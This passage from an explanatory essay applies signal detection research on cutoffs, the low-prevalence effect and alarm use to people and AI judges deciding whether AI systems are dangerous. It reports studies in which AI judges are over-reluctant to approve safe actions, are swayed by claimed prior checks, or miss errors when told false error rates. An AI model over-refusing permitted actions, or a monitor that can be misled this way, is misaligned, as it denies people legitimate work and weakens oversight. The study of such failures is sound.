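Predictive values eliminated the average shortfall for base rates, but students who saw these values almost ignored the payoffs. When Botzer and colleagues later asked another group how they chose a threshold, many described aiming for round figures, such as about 95% certainty after one colour of light and 85% after the other. Predictive values already include the fault rate, so a student who aims for 95% will move the threshold when the fault rate changes. Payoffs don't affect predictive values, so this student has no reason to move the threshold when the payoffs change.

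These students' thresholds looked like those of people who wanted to be right as often as possible. The competition between reward and accuracy would predict much the same thing, but here a rule of thumb seems to have produced it. (The students had all taken statistics, where 95% is a customary standard, so other people might aim for a different figure.)

In a second experiment, with 57 students, Botzer and colleagues changed either the fault rate or the payoffs in a way that called for exactly the same shift. Students who saw predictive values made 113% of that shift when the fault rate changed and 35% when the payoffs changed. Students who saw how often the light was right about each kind of product made 33% of the shift for the fault rate and 35% for the payoffs. People usually adjust more to base rates than to payoffs, but these students did so only when the screen described the threshold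 with predictive values.

### When targets are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials containing a target in a visual search task from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

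People miss rare targets partly because they want more evidence before they call something a target. They also stop searching sooner, and someone who never looks at the corner of the bag with the knife in it will miss the knife however lenient their cutoff is. Other misses come from responding too hastily. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people often realised they had passed over a target, and corrected themselves if they had the chance.

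Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The standard deviation describes how much results vary between people, not how much the evidence varies, so we can't tell from the figure what share of the optimal shift people made.

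A study of working radiologists allows a rough estimate of that share. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread the additions over nine months so that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of cases, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

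| | Clinic (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| Beta implied by these rates | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the stakes were the same in the laboratory and the clinic, beta should have been 99 times as large in the clinic. The radiologists' beta was only about twice as large, which is 16% of the optimal shift. But if they had made the full shift from their laboratory cutoff, they would have missed more than 90% of the cancers.

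The best cutoff depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer. With cancer in 1% of cases, a beta of 1.2 is optimal if a miss is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. The radiologists were too strict if a miss is 500 times as bad, and too lenient if it is 20 times as bad. Responding more fully to the base rate would have made them miss more cancers. To find more, they would have had to give more weight to the harm of missing one.

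The 16% is only a rough figure. A miss may have seemed less serious in the laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on the readings, and that alone would make the right shift smaller. Radiologists also look for anything suspicious enough to need further tests, which *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) puts at perhaps 5–10% of screening cases. Even at that base rate, beta should have been at least nine times as large in the clinic as in the laboratory. Sensitivity seems to have been lower in the clinic, with a d' of about 1.4 instead of 1.8, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

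Some targets are much rarer than cancer as a whole. Architectural distortion, a sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, Mitroff and Biggs noted in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. They analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So people can miss a particular kind of target very often even when targets in general are fairly common.

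### Feedback and rewards

People need some way of knowing that targets are rare before they can become stricter. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Caruso and colleagues had experts and novices look for cancerous blood cells. They found that criteria shifted considerably further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Both groups became stricter with this feedback when cancerous cells were rare, but neither group's criterion shifted significantly without it.

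People can even shift their criterion in the opposite direction from the one the base rate warrants. When Levari and colleagues had people sort items one at a time without feedback, they became more lenient about a category as it became rarer. If people expect a certain number of targets and see few clear ones, they may start to doubt their idea of what a target looks like.

Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for workplaces where people seldom find out whether they were right. But the problem still occurs there. Radiologists rarely learn immediately whether a screening decision was correct, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic, presumably because they already knew that cancer was rare.

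Rewards can offset some of the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people missed fewer rare targets when those targets earned more, but that prevalence had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. The search task had several kinds of target, so it doesn't measure a single cutoff. However, the Texas observers also gave base rates more weight than payoffs.

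### Following a warning light

An alarm gives its user a second source of evidence. When a good one goes off, a signal becomes more likely, so the user should need less evidence of their own. By Bayes's theorem, an alert should change the logarithm of the user's beta by

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{noise})}{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{signal})}$$

If the alarm stays silent, the same expression gives the change, but with the probabilities of silence. The difference between the user's two cutoffs, measured in ln beta, therefore depends only on the alarm, not on the payoffs or the user's own sensitivity.

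In Meyer and Kuchar's earlier example, a user with a d' of 1 has a best cutoff of −0.69. If an equally sensitive alarm goes off on 79% of signal trials and 42% of noise trials, the user's cutoff should move to −1.32 after an alert and to +0.31 after silence.

People usually move in these directions but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 study by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound with a visual cue to help them. The cue changed their cutoffs by less than it should have, except when it was very reliable. In that case, they seemed to rely on the cue and listen less carefully, even though the sound alone was still the better guide. In 1977, Murrell reported a similar shortfall among people searching for one longer line among 16. A cue helped them only if it showed which group of lines to search.

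In two experiments from 2001, people ran a simulated production task with a red or green warning light. They gave too little weight to informative lights and kept responding to lights that had no connection with the state of the system. So people adjust their reliance on an alarm to its quality, but not enough.

Too little trust does the most harm when the alarm is much better than the user. Suppose the user has a d' of 1, signals and noise are equally common, and both errors are equally bad. The user's accuracy would be:

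| What the user does | Alarm with a d' of 1 | Alarm with a d' of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alarm | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Gives it half its proper weight | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| Gives it its full weight | 74.2% | 84.8% |
| Always does what it indicates | 69.1% | 84.1% |

When an alarm is no better than its users, those who give it half its proper weight still do better than they or the alarm could alone. Users who underweight the better alarm by the same amount would do better if they always followed it. Even a perfect user would add less than one percentage point to what this alarm achieves alone.

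Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, and so had more influence on the outcome than they should have.

### What people will pay for a warning

Someone also has to decide how readily an alarm should go off. Before the fatal blowout on the oil rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at three in the morning. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, use this example to introduce an experiment on how people value the two kinds of error, false alarms and missed dangers.

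Each of the 207 participants started with $25 and could lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball. They could protect themselves for $5, and could also pay for a hint about the ball from a gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black", which produces false alarms, and some always said "white", which produces misses. Participants knew how many of each there were and stated the most they would pay for the hint.

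These are the values of some of the hints to a person who wants to lose as little money as possible on average:

| Chance of a black ball | All gremlins honest | One in five always says "black" | One in five always says "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

False alarms reduce the value of a hint three times as much as misses do when black balls are rare, and the reverse is true when they are common. But participants lowered what they would pay by nearly the same amount for both kinds of error, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10% or 20%, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints whose only errors were false alarms.

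Ugarov and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor mistakes about probability fully explained this pattern. They suspect that many participants didn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", the hint "white" must be true. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection after hearing it, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. When asked how they had decided, 70 people mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins.

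A person with this habit of counting both errors alike would leave an alarm's threshold at neutral, however rare the danger and however bad a miss. This is because the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is lowest at a beta of 1. This is only a prediction, since the participants priced hints and didn't set thresholds. The students on the simulated production line did move their thresholds, so they can't all have treated the two errors as the same.

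### Remedies

Experience alone doesn't seem to remove the shortfall. The radiologists at the screening service had 5 to 30 years of experience, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their criteria. On the simulated production line, thresholds for low and high fault rates moved only slightly further apart over four rounds. Practice with feedback has more effect, but in a search for rare targets it mainly teaches people that targets are rare, which makes them miss more.

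The best-known remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to make targets common for a while. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Airport screeners who examined five sets of X-rayed bags responded similarly. They found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, which contained many, and still did better in the fifth, where weapons were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

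Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such bursts with extra targets scattered through the task. Airports already use something similar to the scattered targets: software that projects fictitious weapons into real bags. In the experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T on 10% of the ordinary trials. Bursts and scattered targets improved detection about equally, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a later experiment, which tracked people's eyes as they looked for either a T or an O, scattered targets raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%.

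This improvement probably came from people being more likely to look at the target, not from a more lenient cutoff. Once they had looked at it, they were no more likely to recognise it. The extra targets seem to have taught them what to look for. In another experiment, extra targets didn't help people find a kind of target that never appeared among them, so showing screeners extra guns might do little to help them find a bomb. A T is also easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so a more lenient cutoff could have made little difference in these experiments. In bags and mammograms, where a target can be hard to recognise, a more lenient cutoff may well be part of the benefit, which would explain the false alarms in the study by Wolfe and colleagues.

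*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that breast screening with extra targets inserted was no more sensitive than having two people read every case.

Changing what people believe about their errors can also help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes giving people untrue reports about their performance. But Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too lenient. Feedback based on an optimal classifier avoids the deception, though the Texas laboratory tested it on payoffs and not on rare targets.

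Another option is to set the cutoff automatically. In a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, which Botzer and colleagues describe, some people set an alarm's threshold themselves while others used one that was automatically optimal. Those who set it themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but still performed almost as well as the others, as one would expect if the reward curve was fairly flat.

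On the simulated production line, setting the threshold automatically would have helped much more than showing students predictive values did. Students without extra information lost an average of 11.8 points per product, and those with predictive values lost 8.7. With the best thresholds, a student who always followed the light would have lost only about 5. Most of the predictive-values group's loss beyond those 5 points came from differences between students, changes over time, and occasional refusals to follow the light. If everyone in the group had always used its average threshold and followed the light, they would have lost less than 6 points. A display that corrects the average shortfall can therefore leave many people with poor thresholds.

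An automatic threshold can also work with human judgement. A radiologist could rate how suspicious a mammogram looks, and a formula could use the base rate and the stakes to set the cutoff for further tests. A rating also preserves information that a yes-or-no answer loses. By Meyer and Kuchar's figures, two equally good detectors with a d' of 1 can reach a combined d' of 1.41 if both report the full strength of their evidence, but only about 1.30 if one of them just says yes or no.

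The case for this remedy is theoretical, and it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a rating means the same thing whatever the base rate. Evans and colleagues mention a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't affect how well radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal cases, but did affect their confidence ratings. If radiologists already lower their ratings because cancer is rare, a formula that then applies the base rate will count it twice and miss more cancers. Someone would have to check the ratings regularly against cases with known outcomes, at the prevalence the radiologists actually face.

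## Would people judging whether an AI system is dangerous under-adjust too?

Deciding whether an AI system is dangerous resembles deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer. The evidence is inconclusive, dangerous systems are presumably rare, and missing one could be far worse than holding back a safe one. If evaluators give the stakes too little weight, as lab volunteers do, they will approve systems they should have stopped.

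No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people under-adjust when judging if an AI system is dangerous, and there are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory figures apply. Language models, which now do some of this judging, also set their cutoffs in the wrong place, though less predictably than people do.

### What the inference rests on

Here a signal is a dangerous system, a miss is approving one, and a false alarm is stopping a safe one. A strict cutoff requires more evidence of danger before a system is stopped, so it results in a permissive safety policy.

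The best argument for expecting evaluators to under-adjust is that people do so in very different tasks, from judging dots and tones to responding to warning lights whose error rates they can read on a screen. Experience doesn't reliably help. The argument also assumes, more doubtfully, that how people respond to odds of 3:1 is evidence of how they respond to odds of hundreds to one.

A direct test would give people evidence about AI systems, vary how many are dangerous or how serious each kind of error is, and measure how far people move their cutoff for calling a system dangerous. Most research on human oversight has not done this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents (AI programs that do programming tasks largely on their own), describes the field as largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial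 checking tasks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have come to demand more evidence of a fault before objecting. But the code may also have improved, or they may have learned to recognise good code.

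We can't infer an evaluator's criterion just from how often they flag AI systems as dangerous. Suppose an evaluator with a d' of 2 flags 20% of systems. Their criterion is 0.13 standard deviations below neutral if 1% of the systems are dangerous, but 0.45 above neutral if 20% are. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which of the evaluator's answers were wrong.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. They were often highly confident after missing one, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct their confidence. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a single success seems to have been enough to make people relax. However, people who found a defect also tended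 to spend longer on the task, so the failure may have made them look harder without changing how much evidence they wanted.

People don't always neglect the consequences of an error. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. They were told that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge whether they were in danger, yet the ratings depended most on where people stood in relation to the tracks. Perhaps stakes have more influence when evaluators can see who might get hurt than when they read that they will lose 500 points for a miss. But the participants gave a score from 0 to 100 and didn't have to approve or reject anything, so the experiment can't show how far the stakes would have moved a cutoff.

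### One dangerous system in a hundred

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 AI system in 100 is dangerous, that a miss does as much harm as 500 false alarms, and that evaluators have a d' of 2. As in radiology, the low base rate favors a strict cutoff while the high stakes favor a lenient one. Optimal beta is 99/500, or about 0.2, so the stakes outweigh the base rate and the cutoff should be lenient.

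An evaluator might make three quarters of the optimal shift for the base rate and one third of the optimal shift for the payoffs, roughly the shares in the 2026 online experiment. This evaluator would act as if the odds against danger were 31:1 and a miss were only eight times as bad as a false alarm. The resulting beta would be about 4, which is above the neutral value of 1, while the optimal beta is below 1.

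These are the results for 10,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 500.

| Evaluator | Beta | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.2 | 4 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Makes three quarters of both shifts | 0.3 | 5 | 3,400 | 6,100 |
| Makes one third of both shifts | 0.6 | 10 | 2,300 | 7,400 |
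| Neutral | 1 | 16 | 1,600 | 9,500 |
| Makes three quarters of the base-rate shift and one third of the payoff shift | 4 | 38 | 450 | 19,300 |

Someone who underweights the base rate and the stakes equally does fairly well, because the cutoff stays on the correct side of neutral. The uneven evaluator does twice as badly as someone who ignores both, and would also do better by stopping every system, which would cost 9,900. When base rate and stakes conflict, uneven adjustment can therefore be worse than no adjustment. Reminding evaluators how rare danger is, without getting them to take the stakes more seriously, could also make their decisions worse.

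The damage is greater when the evidence is weak. At a d' of 0.5, the optimal evaluator stops nearly every system and incurs a loss of about 9,900, while a neutral evaluator incurs a loss of about 24,000. The uneven evaluator approves more than 99% of the dangerous systems and incurs a loss of nearly 50,000.

These results depend heavily on the two shares, which were measured at odds and payoffs of 3:1. Nobody has measured them at 99:1 and 500:1 in this kind of task. In the easy version, where d' was 2.16, the Texas observers' shares were 93% for odds and 74% for payoffs, which would give a beta of about 0.7 and a cost of 8,100, lower than with a neutral criterion. The radiologists' rough share of 16% came from odds of 99:1. Combined with a one-third share for payoffs, it would give a beta of about 0.26 and a cost only slightly above the minimum, because under-adjusting for the odds would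 nearly cancel under-adjusting for the payoffs.

The ratio between the shares matters most. With these odds and stakes, the cutoff ends up on the wrong side of neutral whenever the payoff share is less than about 74% of the base-rate share. Most comparisons at moderate odds have found a larger share for base rates, but it isn't clear that the gap stays as wide at long odds. The calculation also assumes that people add the two influences, which individuals often don't.

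### Unknown odds and written rules

Experimenters know the optimal cutoff for their tasks, but nobody knows it for judging AI danger. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that base rates for the gravest misuse, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, are contested and largely unmeasured. The costs of errors are no clearer. If the share of dangerous systems could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and a miss could be as bad as 50 false alarms or 5,000, optimal beta could be anything from 0.002 to 20. Evaluators could then defend almost any cutoff as optimal.

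In that situation, disagreement about the facts may matter more than a failure to adjust fully to them, but evaluators could still under-adjust. An evaluator who thinks that danger is 1% likely and that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm can still use a cutoff that doesn't fit those beliefs. Researchers could test for this by asking evaluators for their own estimates and comparing those with their decisions.

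Another difference is that people in experiments make hundreds of quick decisions, often with feedback, whereas an evaluator of AI systems may make a handful a year and rarely find out which were wrong. Evaluators therefore have little opportunity for the gradual learning that produces some of the laboratory effects. But people adjust too little even without feedback, and even when the odds and payoffs are on the screen. Evaluators also have time to think, though this helps only if they use it to calculate.

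Several people usually share the decision about an important AI system, but their individual errors don't always cancel. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal, knowing what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies whichever answer most voters favour. In a field experiment with paid labellers, misses fell when half of the images used for feedback were cancerous, though the proportion in the rest stayed at 20%. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped, especially when the researchers corrected the combined probabilities for bias.

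The voting rule also moves the group's cutoff. Suppose three of the uneven evaluators from the example examine each system using independent evidence. If two must object before the group stops a system, the loss falls from 19,300 to about 16,000. If one objection is enough, it falls to about 4,000, which is lower than the best a single evaluator could achieve. In practice, evaluators who read the same test results will make many of the same mistakes, so a panel would gain less. But a rule that lets any member stop a system can make up for members who require too much evidence before objecting.

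Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt the inference is that organisations can decide in advance what evidence would stop a release, and write it down. They then needn't rely on anyone's intuition about how much is enough.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question under the name *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) points out that this argument leaves open how sure is sure enough, and proposes using signal detection theory to answer that. The theory's formula for the threshold includes the base rate, which Kaivanto and Steel say the philosophical debate has largely overlooked. The formula also settles a dispute about whether scientists should weigh only the harm of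 being wrong or also the benefit of being right, since its payoff ratio depends on the difference between the two.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the values that a threshold implies. In the example, a beta of 4 makes sense only if a miss is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, but the evaluator had said 500. People who can't feel that their cutoff is misplaced might still notice that 25 is far too low, so this could be a useful check on written rules as well as intuitions.

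A person's threshold may not reflect their values, though. As Kaivanto and Steel acknowledge, other philosophers have pointed out that people may choose a threshold out of convenience or habit. A scientist who uses a significance level of 0.05 hasn't necessarily weighed the two errors and found that level appropriate. Likewise, an evaluator who uses a strict cutoff isn't necessarily indifferent to danger.

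A written rule can also show how weak the evidence from a reassuring test is. Kaur considers *red-team* tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one does so half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio of danger to safety is 0.77, which is hardly evidence. With the odds and stakes of the earlier example, an evaluator following the rule would approve the model only if the ratio were below about 0.2. By Kaur's formula, reaching that ratio would take about 3,200 independent prompts with no harmful answers. The uneven evaluator, with a beta of 4, would approve the model without testing it.

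A written threshold removes the need to combine the odds and stakes by intuition, but someone still has to choose the base rate and the costs used to set it, and may underweight the stakes in doing so. Someone also has to judge whether an ambiguous result counts as a harmful answer, and that judgement depends on a cutoff that nobody has written down.

### Too many alarms

Evaluators could also err in the other direction and stop too many safe systems. One reason to expect this is the *description-experience gap*, which is people's tendency to give a rare event too much weight when they read its probability and too little when they learn it from experience (Haines, Kvam and Turner, 2023, *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*). For example, people offered a choice between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4 tend to take the $3 if they read the odds. If they have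 to learn the odds by sampling both options, they tend to choose the gamble, as if the chance of getting nothing were less than 20%.

Most people know about dangerous AI systems from reading reports rather than from catching one themselves, so they may treat a 1% chance of danger as larger than it is. If they gave the base rate half its proper weight, they would treat odds of 99:1 against danger as about 10:1. This is still under-adjustment to the base rate, but here it lowers the cutoff for calling a system dangerous. An evaluator who did this while giving the stakes their full weight would stop about 83% of the safe systems in the example and miss almost none of the dangerous ones. The total cost would be about 8,300, well below the 19,300 of the evaluator who errs in the other direction.

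Reviewers with long experience might make the opposite mistake. If 1 in 100 systems is dangerous, a reviewer who has examined 20 has an 82% chance of never having seen a dangerous one. Small samples like this could explain this mistake, and so could people's tendency to give more weight to recent events, which are usually the common ones. An organisation could therefore become more permissive as its reviewers accumulate uneventful cases, even though the risk hasn't changed.

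It is unclear how far these findings apply to detection. The experiments used gambles, in which people choose between prizes without having to interpret ambiguous evidence. Haines and colleagues also cite two 2016 studies in which the gap was reversed, with people giving rare events more weight after experience than after description. They argue that researchers may have misread the weights because the usual analysis assumes people remember every outcome perfectly. Their simulations showed that ordinary learning can make people appear to distort probabilities when they don't.

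Blame could push reviewers towards too many alarms as well. A reviewer who would lose their job for approving a dangerous system, but would hear nothing about delaying a safe one, has a personal incentive to stop almost everything. Reviewers could instead approve too many systems at a company where everyone notices a late product and few people ever learn that a release was riskier than it looked. Since reviewers' incentives could favour either error, blame can't be assumed to cancel the tendency to underweight the stakes.

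### Do AI judges escape the problem?

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. Recent measurements suggest that AI judges have misplaced cutoffs too, so they may not be a simple way around human conservatism, even though a model doesn't get bored and can follow an explicit rule.

Some AI models need strong evidence before they call something dangerous. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested a model that judges from photographs whether a building is safe after an earthquake. It flagged only 27% of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others, which corresponds to a d' of 1.52 and a c of +1.35, or a beta of nearly 8. By Kaivanto and Steel's reverse calculation, that cutoff makes sense only if a false alarm is about ten times as bad as leaving an unsafe building open. Zhou then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear in pictures unrelated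 to buildings. The model now flagged 76% of the unsafe buildings and, Zhou's figures imply, about 10 of the 28 others. Its cutoff had become much less strict, and its sensitivity had fallen somewhat.

Others raise too many alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The recommendations came with varying accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked them. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the account said. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most easily influenced model went from rejecting 58% of the *correct* recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two models from Anthropic, the most advanced in the test, barely changed. The other three models' cutoffs depended partly on how the case was presented, and labelling each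 customer review with the restaurant it described removed much of the problem, though not all of it.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the criteria of 44 open models, which anyone can download. Each question described a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked whether using the tool was wise. A rule computed how much the tool would help or harm, which gave every model the same evidence scale. The researchers could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to say yes. Larger models were better at telling good actions from bad ones, but size did not determine the criterion. Two equally large versions of one model had criteria on opposite sides of the correct boundary.

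Part of this reluctance was a preference for the word "no". When Dong and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" meant acting, four of the 16 models they tested had a criterion close to the correct one, but the other 12 were still too reluctant to act. As in Zhou's experiment, changing a model's internal activity moved its criterion, this time without significantly changing its sensitivity. Neither experiment varied the base rate or the costs, so neither shows whether a model's criterion moves far enough when these change.

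Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varied the base rate by telling six models that 20% or 80% of a set of German texts were AI-written, then asked them whether texts came from a human or an AI. Between those two figures, the odds change by a factor of 16. Before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models made only 6% to 51% of the ideal shift in log-odds. After that training, five of the six overshot, making 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal shift. For one model, stating the human share before the AI share cut the shift almost in half.

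The overshoot may be smaller than it looks, because the trained models also responded more extremely to the texts. The weight of the odds relative to the texts rose for most of the models but not all. The trained models were also poor at the task, and in a third of the comparisons they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the base rate. Still, a judge that overweights the base rate would be a bad choice for finding rare dangers, since it would need even more evidence to call something dangerous than people who underweight the base rate.

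Models have trouble with costs as well. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models how likely an event was, such as a student dropping out, then changed the costs of acting and not acting while keeping the evidence the same. If unnecessary support for the student costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, a model should offer support whenever it puts the probability of dropping out above 9%. When they had to answer immediately, the models contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. When asked to reason step by step, three of the models did so in only 5% to 8% of decisions. Training on examples helped further, but less so with unfamiliar kinds of payoff.

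These contradictions could come from adjusting too little, too much or in the wrong direction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a clearer case of adjusting too little. Models gained one point for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. On hard questions, models kept answering even when the penalty was far larger than the reward.

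One AI reviewer came closer to what its instructions called for. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had it check figures in company briefs drafted by another AI, and told it the drafter's error rate and the costs. It checked either nearly everything or hardly anything, and switched near the point where checking became worthwhile. But when Lijo told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. An AI judge that uses the odds and stakes well will still fail if it is given incorrect values for them, and nobody is sure what the correct values are for AI danger.

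Most of these models are small or no longer the latest, so stronger ones may do better. Yamin and colleagues describe earlier tests in which leading models were imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. With any model, it is safer to ask only how likely danger is, before mentioning costs, and to apply the threshold with a formula. The models in Yamin and colleagues' experiment often changed their stated probabilities once they saw the costs. They also rarely noticed when a cost was missing. They correctly identified which costs they had been told in only 11% to 43% of cases when they answered immediately and had no special training.
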